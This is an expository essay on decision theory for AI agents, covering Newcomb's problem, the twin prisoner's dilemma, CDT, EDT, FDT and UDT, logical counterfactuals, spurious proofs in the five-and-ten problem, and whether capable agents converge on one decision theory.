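# Logical counterfactuals and whether capable agents converge on one decision theory

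## What would it mean for capable agents to converge on one decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should choose among its options given its beliefs and values. Each particular rule for choosing is also called a decision theory. Philosophers have disagreed about the right rule for more than half a century, mainly over problems in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, or in which someone else reasons just as the agent does. Some people who think about advanced AI expect sufficiently capable agents to converge on the same rule, because agents that can inspect and rewrite their own way of choosing would find and fix its flaws. Others think a decision theory is more like a set of values, about which two equally intelligent agents can keep disagreeing however long they reflect.

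### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already come and gone, and she put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

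The main decision theories use the same formula. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, then adds up the products. It picks the option with the highest total. The theories differ over how to interpret the "if" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*).

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected physical effects. It holds fixed everything its act cannot affect, including whether box B is full. If the box is full with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it typically leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

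Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. An EDT agent evaluates each act by conditioning its beliefs on having taken it, as if it had just learned that it did. Box B is 99% likely to be full given that the agent one-boxes, and 1% likely given that it two-boxes. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

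Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses the output that would be best if its decision algorithm returned that output wherever the algorithm is run or predicted. The predictor used an accurate model of the agent's algorithm, so when an FDT agent supposes that the algorithm returns "one box", it supposes that the model did too, except in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. Levinstein and Soares later defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

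The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second player. An agent and her psychological twin both know that they reason in the same way. They sit in separate rooms, unable to communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing.

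A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed. If *q* is the probability that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent who is sure that her twin will match her expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects. An FDT agent gets the same two figures by asking which choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should produce. EDT and FDT agents therefore both cooperate.

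EDT and FDT agree in the cases so far, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, but smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. A standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. A lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent treats the lesion as fixed when it considers a different output. Some versions of EDT permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that these versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.

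In most choices, an act is correlated only with things it causes, so the three readings of "if" give the same totals and the three agents act alike.

### Policies, logical facts and reflection

A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the whole policy that looks best from the agent's beliefs before the observations. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will rescue it only if she expects to be paid $1,000 in town. She reads faces with 99% accuracy, and the agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once safely in town, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. Based on the agent's beliefs in the desert, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and a policy of refusing has an expected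 cost of $990,000, so a UDT agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses among policies. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online explainer, groups such rules into a family of "logical decision theories" in which none is clearly ahead.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not computed. For example, the definition of pi determines the digit in its googolth decimal place (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), but nobody has worked it out. An agent that cannot calculate this digit can still sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one in ten. A deterministic program that is still deliberating is similarly uncertain about its own choice, which its code and input already determine.

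A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be so if a logical or mathematical fact were different. If a program returns "one box" on a certain input, that result is as necessary as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. To consider the alternative, an FDT agent has to ask what would follow if the same program returned "two boxes" on the same input. The essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes this imagined world as logically incoherent. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. An agent that is only logically uncertain, say about a digit of pi, avoids this difficulty because it can consider each of the ten answers without knowing which nine are impossible. But an agent that has proved what it will do must suppose something it knows to be false in order to consider doing otherwise.

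An agent is reflectively stable if it would not replace its own decision procedure even if it could. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT fails this test. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before a predictor examines it will become a one-boxer, because the rewriting causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor has already examined it, the agent sees no such benefit and keeps two-boxing. The successor theory that combines these two behaviors is called "son of CDT".

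### Three senses of convergence

Agents converge if they start with different decision procedures and end, after reflection, with procedures that choose alike. To isolate the effect of the procedures, we have to compare agents with the same beliefs and values, since two followers of CDT will act differently if one wants money and the other wants fame. Even then, "alike" can be read strictly, loosely or very loosely.

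In the strict sense, capable agents converge if they come to hold the same decision theory for the same reasons. The formula for functional decision theory (FDT) takes as input an account of which facts would change if the output of the agent's decision algorithm changed, so two agents could both call themselves functional decision theorists while using different accounts. To hold the same theory, they must also use the same account.

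On a looser reading, agents converge if they would make the same choices in all possible problems, even if they reason differently. Two decision theories might be equivalent in this way, just as two methods of multiplication give the same product. But EDT and FDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. Because they agree in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, watching agents in only those two problems would not show which of the two theories they follow.

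On the very loose reading, agents converge if they make the same choices in the problems they actually meet. If every real decision were of the ordinary kind, in which an act is correlated only with its own effects, then CDT, EDT and FDT agents would already have converged in this sense, and their disagreement about predictors would have no practical importance. That is hard to assume for AI systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among many agents, describes AIs that are instances of the same base model and so share parts of their decision-making. Two such instances with the same instructions are close to being the twins in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

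### The argument against convergence

One argument holds that reflection has no determinate place to lead. It has four steps:

1. An agent that reflects on decision procedures judges them by what would happen if it used them.
2. For the procedures in question, this judgement needs logical counterfactuals, and these have no determinate account.
3. Rival accounts of logical counterfactuals recommend different acts.
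4. Further reflection does not remove the difference.

It would follow that where an agent ends depends on where it began.

The CDT agent that turns itself into a one-boxer is already judging procedures by their results. It needs only physical cause and effect to do so, because it rewrites itself before the prediction is made. But the argument is about procedures such as FDT and UDT, whose followers treat a prediction as depending on their choice even after the predictor has left. Yudkowsky and Soares found that an agent comparing these procedures must still suppose something impossible, even if it asks "What if I used a different procedure?" instead of "What if my procedure gave a different output?" The predictor modelled the procedure the agent actually has. To learn how it would fare with another one, the agent must imagine the predictor's model of the actual procedure behaving as the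 other would, which is a logical counterfactual.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) named logical counterfactuals as a promising subject for research. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of them the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems. So did Wei Dai in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where he asked how to define these conditionals and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. Candidate definitions exist, including some built on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences.

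An example from *Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 post, shows how candidate decision theories can disagree about an act. The post starts with a diagram in which arrows run from the output of the agent's algorithm to the things that depend on it. To suppose a different output, the agent changes that one entry and works out the rest. It must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead into the entry, and whether to forget anything it has observed about what lies downstream. An agent that forgets will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, whether or not it cuts the arrows. Now suppose the agent has proved that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep it alive. An agent that forgets will burn the money if it leaves the arrows in place, but keep it if it cuts them.

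The claim that reflection does not remove such differences rests on a circularity. An agent comparing two accounts of logical counterfactuals has to ask what would happen if it adopted each one, and it can only answer using the account it already has. If each account comes out best by its own standard, two agents that start with different accounts will each keep their own.

Existing AI systems do not all start with the same view of decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. The experimenters then trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on dilemmas against copies of itself. They drew several answers to the same dilemma, scored each by how it would fare on average against the others in its group, and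 reinforced those that beat the group's average. Under that scheme, a defector never scores below the average and a cooperator never scores above it. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On a 130-question benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers moved from favouring EDT alone to favouring CDT alone, and 2 moved the other way. The experimenters had designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and a model's answer to a question is very different from the conclusion a capable agent would reach after reflection. But training can evidently change the view from which such reflection would start.

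### An unknown target and a missing one

"No determinate account" could mean that nobody has found the correct account of logical counterfactuals, or that there is none to find. The argument needs the second, stronger claim. Suppose two agents guess different values for the googolth digit of pi. That digit has a correct value, so with enough computation both agents would arrive at it, whatever they first guessed. Now suppose they are asked which number comes next after 1, 2 and 4, and are given no rule. One doubles each time and says 8. The other adds one, then two, then three, and says 7. More computation would not help them agree, because nothing in the question favours either rule, which makes the question indeterminate, meaning that it has no single correct answer.

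If logical counterfactuals are like the digit of pi, there is a right account of them, and capable agents that start with different accounts are mistaken or guessing. They could in principle converge by discovering the right account through reflection, though they may run out of time or computing power first. If logical counterfactuals are like the unfinished sequence, no right account exists. Agents might still come to make the same choices because they share an origin or because their circumstances pushed them the same way, but not because each worked out the right answer.

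People working on the subject have taken both views. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be contradictions. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an essay on a wider question, denies that there is a well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. In *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel saw a tension between such anti-realism, which is common in the online "rationalist" community where much of this work began, and that community's search for the correct decision theory. But anti-realism about decision theories is a separate claim from indeterminacy in logical counterfactuals. A follower of CDT could hold that CDT is correct and that logical counterfactuals are a confused idea that no rational agent needs.

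The answer could also differ from one logical counterfactual to another. Perhaps it is determinate that if a program cooperated, an exact copy given the same input would cooperate too, but indeterminate what a program sharing half its code would do. Capable agents could then agree about exact copies and still disagree about less similar programs.

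## Why does a choice seem to require supposing something logically impossible?

An agent that compares its options has to consider what would happen under options it will not take. Suppose a deterministic program A, which always gives the same output for the same input, must choose between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Given a description of the situation, A returns "$100". It is a mathematical fact that A gives this output for this input, so it is impossible for A to return "$1" on the same input. Yet to find that $100 is the better choice, A has to consider what would follow if it returned "$1".

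Impossible suppositions are a poor guide to action because, in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Mathematicians rely on this when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive an absurdity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), applied the same standard to Newcomb's problem. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that box B is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

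### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses conditional probabilities in place of such suppositions. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the act. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that this fails if the world is deterministic and the agent's description of it is accurate enough. The description gives probability zero to every act the agent will not take, so the calculation for those acts divides zero by zero. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued for treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent could then have a value for these cases, but its ordinary probabilities would not determine that value.

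In the version of EDT that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, the agent leaves out any act with probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take the $1 therefore considers only that option and takes it, so its certainty turns out to be correct. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent will one-box or two-box depending on which it starts out certain it will do.

A little randomness would keep any act from having probability zero. A cosmic ray could strike the agent's hardware, for example, so perhaps the agent should never completely rule out any act. Yudkowsky and Soares show why this is a poor fix with their Cosmic Ray Problem. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but a cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, and that it would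 take the $100 only if a ray had struck. Taking the $100 then has an expected value of $100 − $1,000 = −$900, while taking the $1 is worth about $1. The agent therefore takes the $1, which confirms its belief.

An EDT agent with the opposite belief, that it almost always takes the $100, would take the $100, because taking the $1 would be a sign of a cosmic ray and would be worth −$999. Experience would confirm this belief too. Two agents with the same theory, values and options can therefore act differently just because they began with different expectations about themselves.

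Randomness lets the agent calculate a number, but that number reflects what would probably have caused the agent to take the $100. The agent needs to know what taking the $100 would bring about. Deliberate exploration, in which an agent sometimes picks an act at random to learn from the result, is a more careful fix of the same kind.

### The supposition in functional decision theory

Alexander Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) puts the three main decision theories in a common notation. In the simplified version below, *x* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world, and V(*x*, *s*) is the value of doing *x* in *s*. A single bar means "given that", as in ordinary conditional probability. A double bar means "on the supposition that", so P(*s* ∥ *x*) is the probability that *s* would be the case if the agent did *x*.

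| Theory | Expected value of act *x*, summed over all states *s* | What the agent considers |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Σ P(*s* ∣ *x*) × V(*x*, *s*) | Learning that it does *x* |
| CDT | Σ P(*s* ∥ *x*) × V(*x*, *s*) | Physically doing *x* |
| FDT | Σ P(*s* ∥ **A returns x**) × V(*x*, *s*) | Its algorithm A returning *x* |

The bold term introduces the impossible supposition. Kocurek treats the algorithm as a mathematical function that scores each option, so "A returns *x*" means *x* gets the highest score. If another option in fact gets the highest score, the bold term is mathematically false.

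Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that takes any logical sentence and yields the agent's beliefs about how things would be if the sentence were true. They could not define one, so they gave the agent a ready-made diagram of what depends on its output. Using ordinary conditional probability instead would turn functional decision theory (FDT) into a kind of evidential decision theory (EDT) that conditions on the output of its own algorithm. But an agent that knows what its algorithm returns gives every other output a probability of zero, so conditioning on any of those outputs again requires dividing by zero.

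The formulas also differ in how their probabilities could be estimated. According to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a researcher could estimate those for EDT by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they did and how they fared. For causal decision theory (CDT), the researcher could run a randomised trial, assigning acts to agents in a way no predictor could foresee. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues could not describe a suitable experiment even in principle. Although a researcher can make a robot pick up a different bill, they cannot make a fixed function give a different answer to the same input.

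Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar problem. In a deterministic world, only one physical act can happen, so a CDT agent also imagines acts it cannot take. This is a fair answer to the complaint that FDT agents claim control over something already settled. But the CDT agent's supposition is easier to make sense of. A world in which A returns "$100" and a faulty robot arm picks up the $1 is odd but consistent, but no consistent world has A itself returning "$1" on that input.

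### Why changing only the physical act is not enough

The physical supposition would be enough for an agent if nothing else in the world ran or modelled its program. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent defects because it treats its copy's act as fixed. But its comparison includes cases where the two agents act differently, which identical deterministic agents with the same input cannot do unless one malfunctions.

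MacDermott and colleagues make the point in terms of compiling, the step that turns a program's source code into machine instructions. A CDT agent imagines its code compiling differently only on its own machine, which would leave the copy unchanged, while an FDT agent imagines the code compiling differently everywhere, which would change them both.

The first kind of change is sometimes the right one to consider. If an engineer could rewrite one of the two agents after the copying, Soares and Fallenstein agree that she should make it defect, because the other agent would stay the same. But an agent that is still running the shared program cannot change its conclusion without its copy doing the same. Cooperating can be better even if the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

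An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, without supposing anything impossible. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a version of EDT that conditions on a whole policy, and does not update on observations, can probably substitute adequately for FDT. In their view, the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. This seriously challenges the idea that agents need logical counterfactuals, but the substitute works only while an agent is unsure of its policy. If the agent becomes certain, every other policy has probability zero. If it is almost certain, choosing another policy may mainly be evidence that something has gone wrong, as in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

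### Two readings of "my algorithm"

Kocurek argues that even FDT does not usually require an impossible supposition, because the phrase "my decision algorithm" has two readings. The phrase "the winning number" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a lottery's winning number was 7, and someone says, "If the winning number had been even, I would have won." If "the winning number" refers to 7 itself, she is imagining that 7 is even, which is impossible. If it refers to whichever number wins, she is imagining that the machine drew, say, an 8.

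On the fixed (*de re*) reading, "my algorithm" refers to A, the function the agent actually runs. Supposing that A returns "$1" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. On the other (*de dicto*) reading, the phrase refers to whatever algorithm the agent has in each possible world. The agent actually runs A, but in some other possible world it runs B, which returns "$1", so the supposition is possible. Schwarz had earlier asked why FDT agents should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act".

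Kocurek thinks that the *de dicto* reading still gives the results that FDT's supporters want. The agent still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because if its algorithm had been different, the predictor would probably have foreseen that. It still smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because a different algorithm would not have changed whether it has the lesion. In Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, guided by a book that correctly predicts where he will be. He should stay in Damascus, because if he fled to Aleppo, the book would have predicted Aleppo and he would also lose a night's sleep.

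Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar idea because the predictor has modelled the procedure that the agent actually uses. The *de dicto* reading does not hold this fact constant, because if the agent had run B, the predictor would have modelled B. That answer works when the prediction comes from examining the agent, but it is less clear that it works when the same algorithm has arisen twice independently. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens, which agree because they compute the same function. If an agent had a distant double like this, it could suppose that it ran a different algorithm and have no obvious reason to suppose that its double did too. The fixed reading connects the two agents because it changes the function they share. None of Kocurek's three cases involves such a double, so they do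 not show that the *de dicto* reading can replace the fixed one everywhere.

Kocurek also identifies a condition, Counterfactual Robustness, under which the impossible supposition returns. Let A be the algorithm that the agent actually runs, and let Â stand for whatever algorithm it runs in each possible world. The condition has two parts:

- P(Â = A ∥ Â returns *x*) = 1
- P(Â = A ∥ A returns *x*) = 1

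On either reading of "its algorithm", the agent is certain that it would still be running A if its algorithm returned *x*. Given this certainty and some modest assumptions about how suppositions work, the two readings are equivalent, so an agent that supposes its algorithm returned "$1" has to suppose that A returned "$1".

Most people do not meet this condition because they have little idea what algorithm they use. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who learns her algorithm through years of therapy or brain scans, or a decision theorist who is certain that she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents, which may be able to read their own source code. These agents were the original motivation for FDT. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even for them, given a suitable treatment of probability and context.

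An agent that has read its own source code meets Counterfactual Robustness only if it also holds "I run A" constant when it imagines a different output. Knowing that it runs A is not enough, because it can still suppose that it ran something else, just as someone who knows that the winning number was 7 can suppose that it was 8.

### Changing the code, or doing without the counterfactual

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, has proposed two ways for agents that know their own code to avoid logical counterfactuals. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes action X, although it felt free to take action Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. It still wants to make sense of the idea that it could have taken Y.

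Under Taylor's first proposal, policy-dependent source code, the robot should think that if it had taken Y, its code would have been another program, B, instead of A, and it would have seen B when it looked. For the programmers to have written B, something earlier must also have been different, such as a random event or the initial state of the universe. The resulting world contains no contradiction. But the robot has to give up the usual assumption that what it observes depends only on what it did beforehand, because the code it saw depends on what it would do afterwards.

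The proposal also leaves open which program B is. Taylor accepts this and says the choice of B makes no difference in most decision problems. In other cases, the robot needs a rule for choosing B. It could pick a program identical to A except for this one output, or the program its programmers would most probably have written if they had not written A. Different rules can lead the robot to imagine different worlds. The proposal replaces an impossible supposition with a possible one, but the robot may still lack a determinate answer about what would have happened.

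Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, raised a further worry. Suppose a robot has learned from many choices that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. The most probable worlds in which its program would still go right may be very different from the actual world, and in those worlds going right might give 100. The robot could then go right because of rewards in a world that has little to do with its own. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to maximise reward returning "right" when left is better. She also expected her approach to have much in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Her approach may therefore share EDT's problem with cosmic rays, where an unusual action is mostly evidence of unusual circumstances.

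Taylor's second proposal is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While it deliberates, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can ask what follows if it takes X and what follows if it takes Y. It reads each "if" as a material conditional, a statement that is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The robot then takes the act with the best guaranteed result.

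This gives the robot a way to choose without any impossible worlds, but the conditionals are useful only while it doesn't know what it will choose. Once it knows that it will take X, every statement beginning "if I take Y" is automatically true, including "if I take Y, disaster follows". If the robot becomes certain too early, it may take X because of this empty statement about Y. The approach also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because an observer who has already worked out what the robot will do can no longer use the conditionals that guided it.

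*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an online post by a published decision theorist, takes a more practical approach. It describes an agent that begins with the act CDT recommends, then looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process, using ordinary tests such as comparing code or trying many inputs. The match can involve some translation, so a calculator that reverses the sign of every answer still matches a normal one. The agent treats its own output as also setting the output of the matching process if it would do better that way, after allowing for the chance that the match is not real. Otherwise it follows CDT. It therefore cooperates with its copy and one-boxes against a predictor that simulates it, but two-boxes against a predictor that relies on a gene.

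The pragmatic agent still imagines outputs it will not produce. It avoids contradictions by drawing only a limited set of conclusions from them. The author concedes that the agent would fail against a predictor that rewarded it for choosing its second-best option, and accepts that agents with different abilities to find matches will "legitimately decide differently". More skilled agents might come to agree as they found the same matches, but only if they also used the same standard for what counts as a match.

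### Which agents still face the problem

Many artificial agents already have fixed outputs. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, but its users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model can be represented as a deterministic function from its input to its output. Its reply to a given prompt is then as fixed as the sum of two numbers.

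A fixed output causes little trouble until the agent works out what that output is. The problem is hardest for an agent that can read its own code and work out what it will do before it acts. Such an agent can avoid supposing something impossible by imagining that it had different code. But an agent that follows FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it asks what would happen if its actual code returned a different output, which is logically impossible.

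## Can proofs or graphs define logical counterfactuals?

Some claims about the logically impossible seem sensible. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different. If they were the same, the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) noted that this conditional would seem just as true after someone proved that P and NP differ, although its "if" part would then imply every statement. They examined two ways for an agent to make such judgements about its own output. It can search for proofs of what follows from each act, or it can change an entry in a diagram of what depends on what.

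### Choosing an act by proof

The proof-based agent reasons about two programs. E computes the outcome of the whole situation. A runs inside E and computes the agent's act. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove.

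The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and works down the list. For each outcome *o* and each act *a*, it asks whether PA proves this sentence:

"If A returns *a*, then E returns *o*."

It takes the first act for which the answer is yes. If it finds no proof, it takes a default act.

In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either act yields 3, because that would require the two copies to act differently. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about A also covers any program that PA can prove equivalent to A, even one written in different code.

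No ordinary program can always tell whether a proof exists, so the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions correctly. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best act, not to build a working agent. A more practical limit is that the agent needs a proof of one definite outcome, which it usually can't get when the outcome depends partly on chance.

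As in Taylor's second proposal, these sentences are automatically true when their first part is false. If PA can prove that a program does not return some act, it can also prove that the act would lead to any outcome you like. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a program can return High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but it always returns Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3. A search that checks Med before High would select Med as the program's best option.

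### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can make the same mistake about its own options. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The program U returns the amount A takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, A spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns 5, then U is *x*, and if A returns 10, then U is *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof and take the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

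The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Whenever PA can prove the sentence "if PA proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA's proofs would accept that sentence for every P, yet PA cannot prove it for every P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that when P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA can prove its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent.

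In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U is 5, and if A returns 10, then U is 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
4. U is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
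6. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true. PA can follow steps 1 to 5, so PA proves this.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. But "if A returns 10, then U is 0" is true only because the agent leaves the $10, and the agent leaves the $10 because it has proved this sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Logical inductors face a version of the problem too.

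Löb's theorem can also lead to good results. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, they would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists.

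### Search order, search length and axioms

The agent in the five-and-ten problem treats the two acts differently, taking the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proof about the values of both acts and takes the better act. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the real values are easy to prove. But a more complicated U could make the proof of the real values much longer without lengthening the spurious one.

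In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a case where U does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof has to include the steps of the calculation, but a spurious proof that the $5 is better can leave them out. If the calculation led to a payout of $0 instead, the same kind of spurious proof could lead the agent to the right act by luck. Slepnev also described an agent that gets its proofs from a helper program, which can make the agent take the $5 even though it supplies only valid proofs.

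Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how search order affects the choices of one class of agents. For each act, such an agent has a list of possible payoffs and records the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it will not take the act, it can prove every payoff, so it records whichever comes first on the list. In the five-and-ten problem, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that an agent takes the $5 if its list for the $5 starts with 5 and its list for the $10 starts with 0. If the list for the $10 starts with 10, the agent takes the $10.

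Two agents with the same values, axioms and rule for choosing can therefore act differently because they check payoffs in different orders. Anyone who can see how U works knows that the agent with $5 could have had $10. That agent made a mistake, so the difference between the two agents does not show that logical counterfactuals are indeterminate.

If two FairBots look only for proofs up to a certain length, they defect when the limit is too low and cooperate once it is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean 4, a system for verifying proofs by computer, to check many results about such programs. Some of these results still depend on open questions about proof length.

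Finally, the choice can depend on the agent's axioms. Suppose one act pays $5, and another pays $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that the second act pays $10, so it takes the $5. If its axioms also include "PA is consistent", it can prove this and takes the $10. Agents could agree here by adopting the stronger axioms, but Gödel's results imply that a similar problem could then arise with the consistency of those axioms.

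### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed blocking spurious proofs with the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will not take some act immediately takes that act. People call this "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to make its own axioms prove something false. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof.

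Slepnev combined the rule with an oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent reasons in a formal system S, such as PA, and follows three steps:

1. If S proves that A does not return some act *a*, return *a*.
2. Otherwise, for each act *a*, find a payoff *u* for which S proves "if A returns *a*, then U is *u*". Give up if there is an act with no such proof.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff found.

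In Newcomb's problem, the agent can read from U's code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing pays $42. The two payoffs for one-boxing contradict each other, so S would prove that the agent does not one-box. By step 1, the agent would then one-box, and S would have proved something false. If S is sound, no such proof exists, so the agent compares the right payoffs and one-boxes.

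Without an oracle, the agent would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and Slepnev objected that any such limit is arbitrary because it does not follow from the problem. With an oracle, the agent can check for proofs of every length. The oracle also prevents S from proving what the agent will do. To prove that the agent gets past step 1, S would have to prove that some statement has no proof in S. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so S would thereby prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, S cannot do this if it is consistent. We can still conclude that the agent one-boxes by assuming that S is sound.

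Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has the same protection built in when the agent evaluates itself, because it checks the best outcome first. If PA proved that the agent would not take some act, it would also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that act, contradicting the proof, or another act that really does lead to the best outcome. For the agents with payoff lists, Benson-Tilsen showed that starting every list with the highest possible payoff (or with infinity) is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs.

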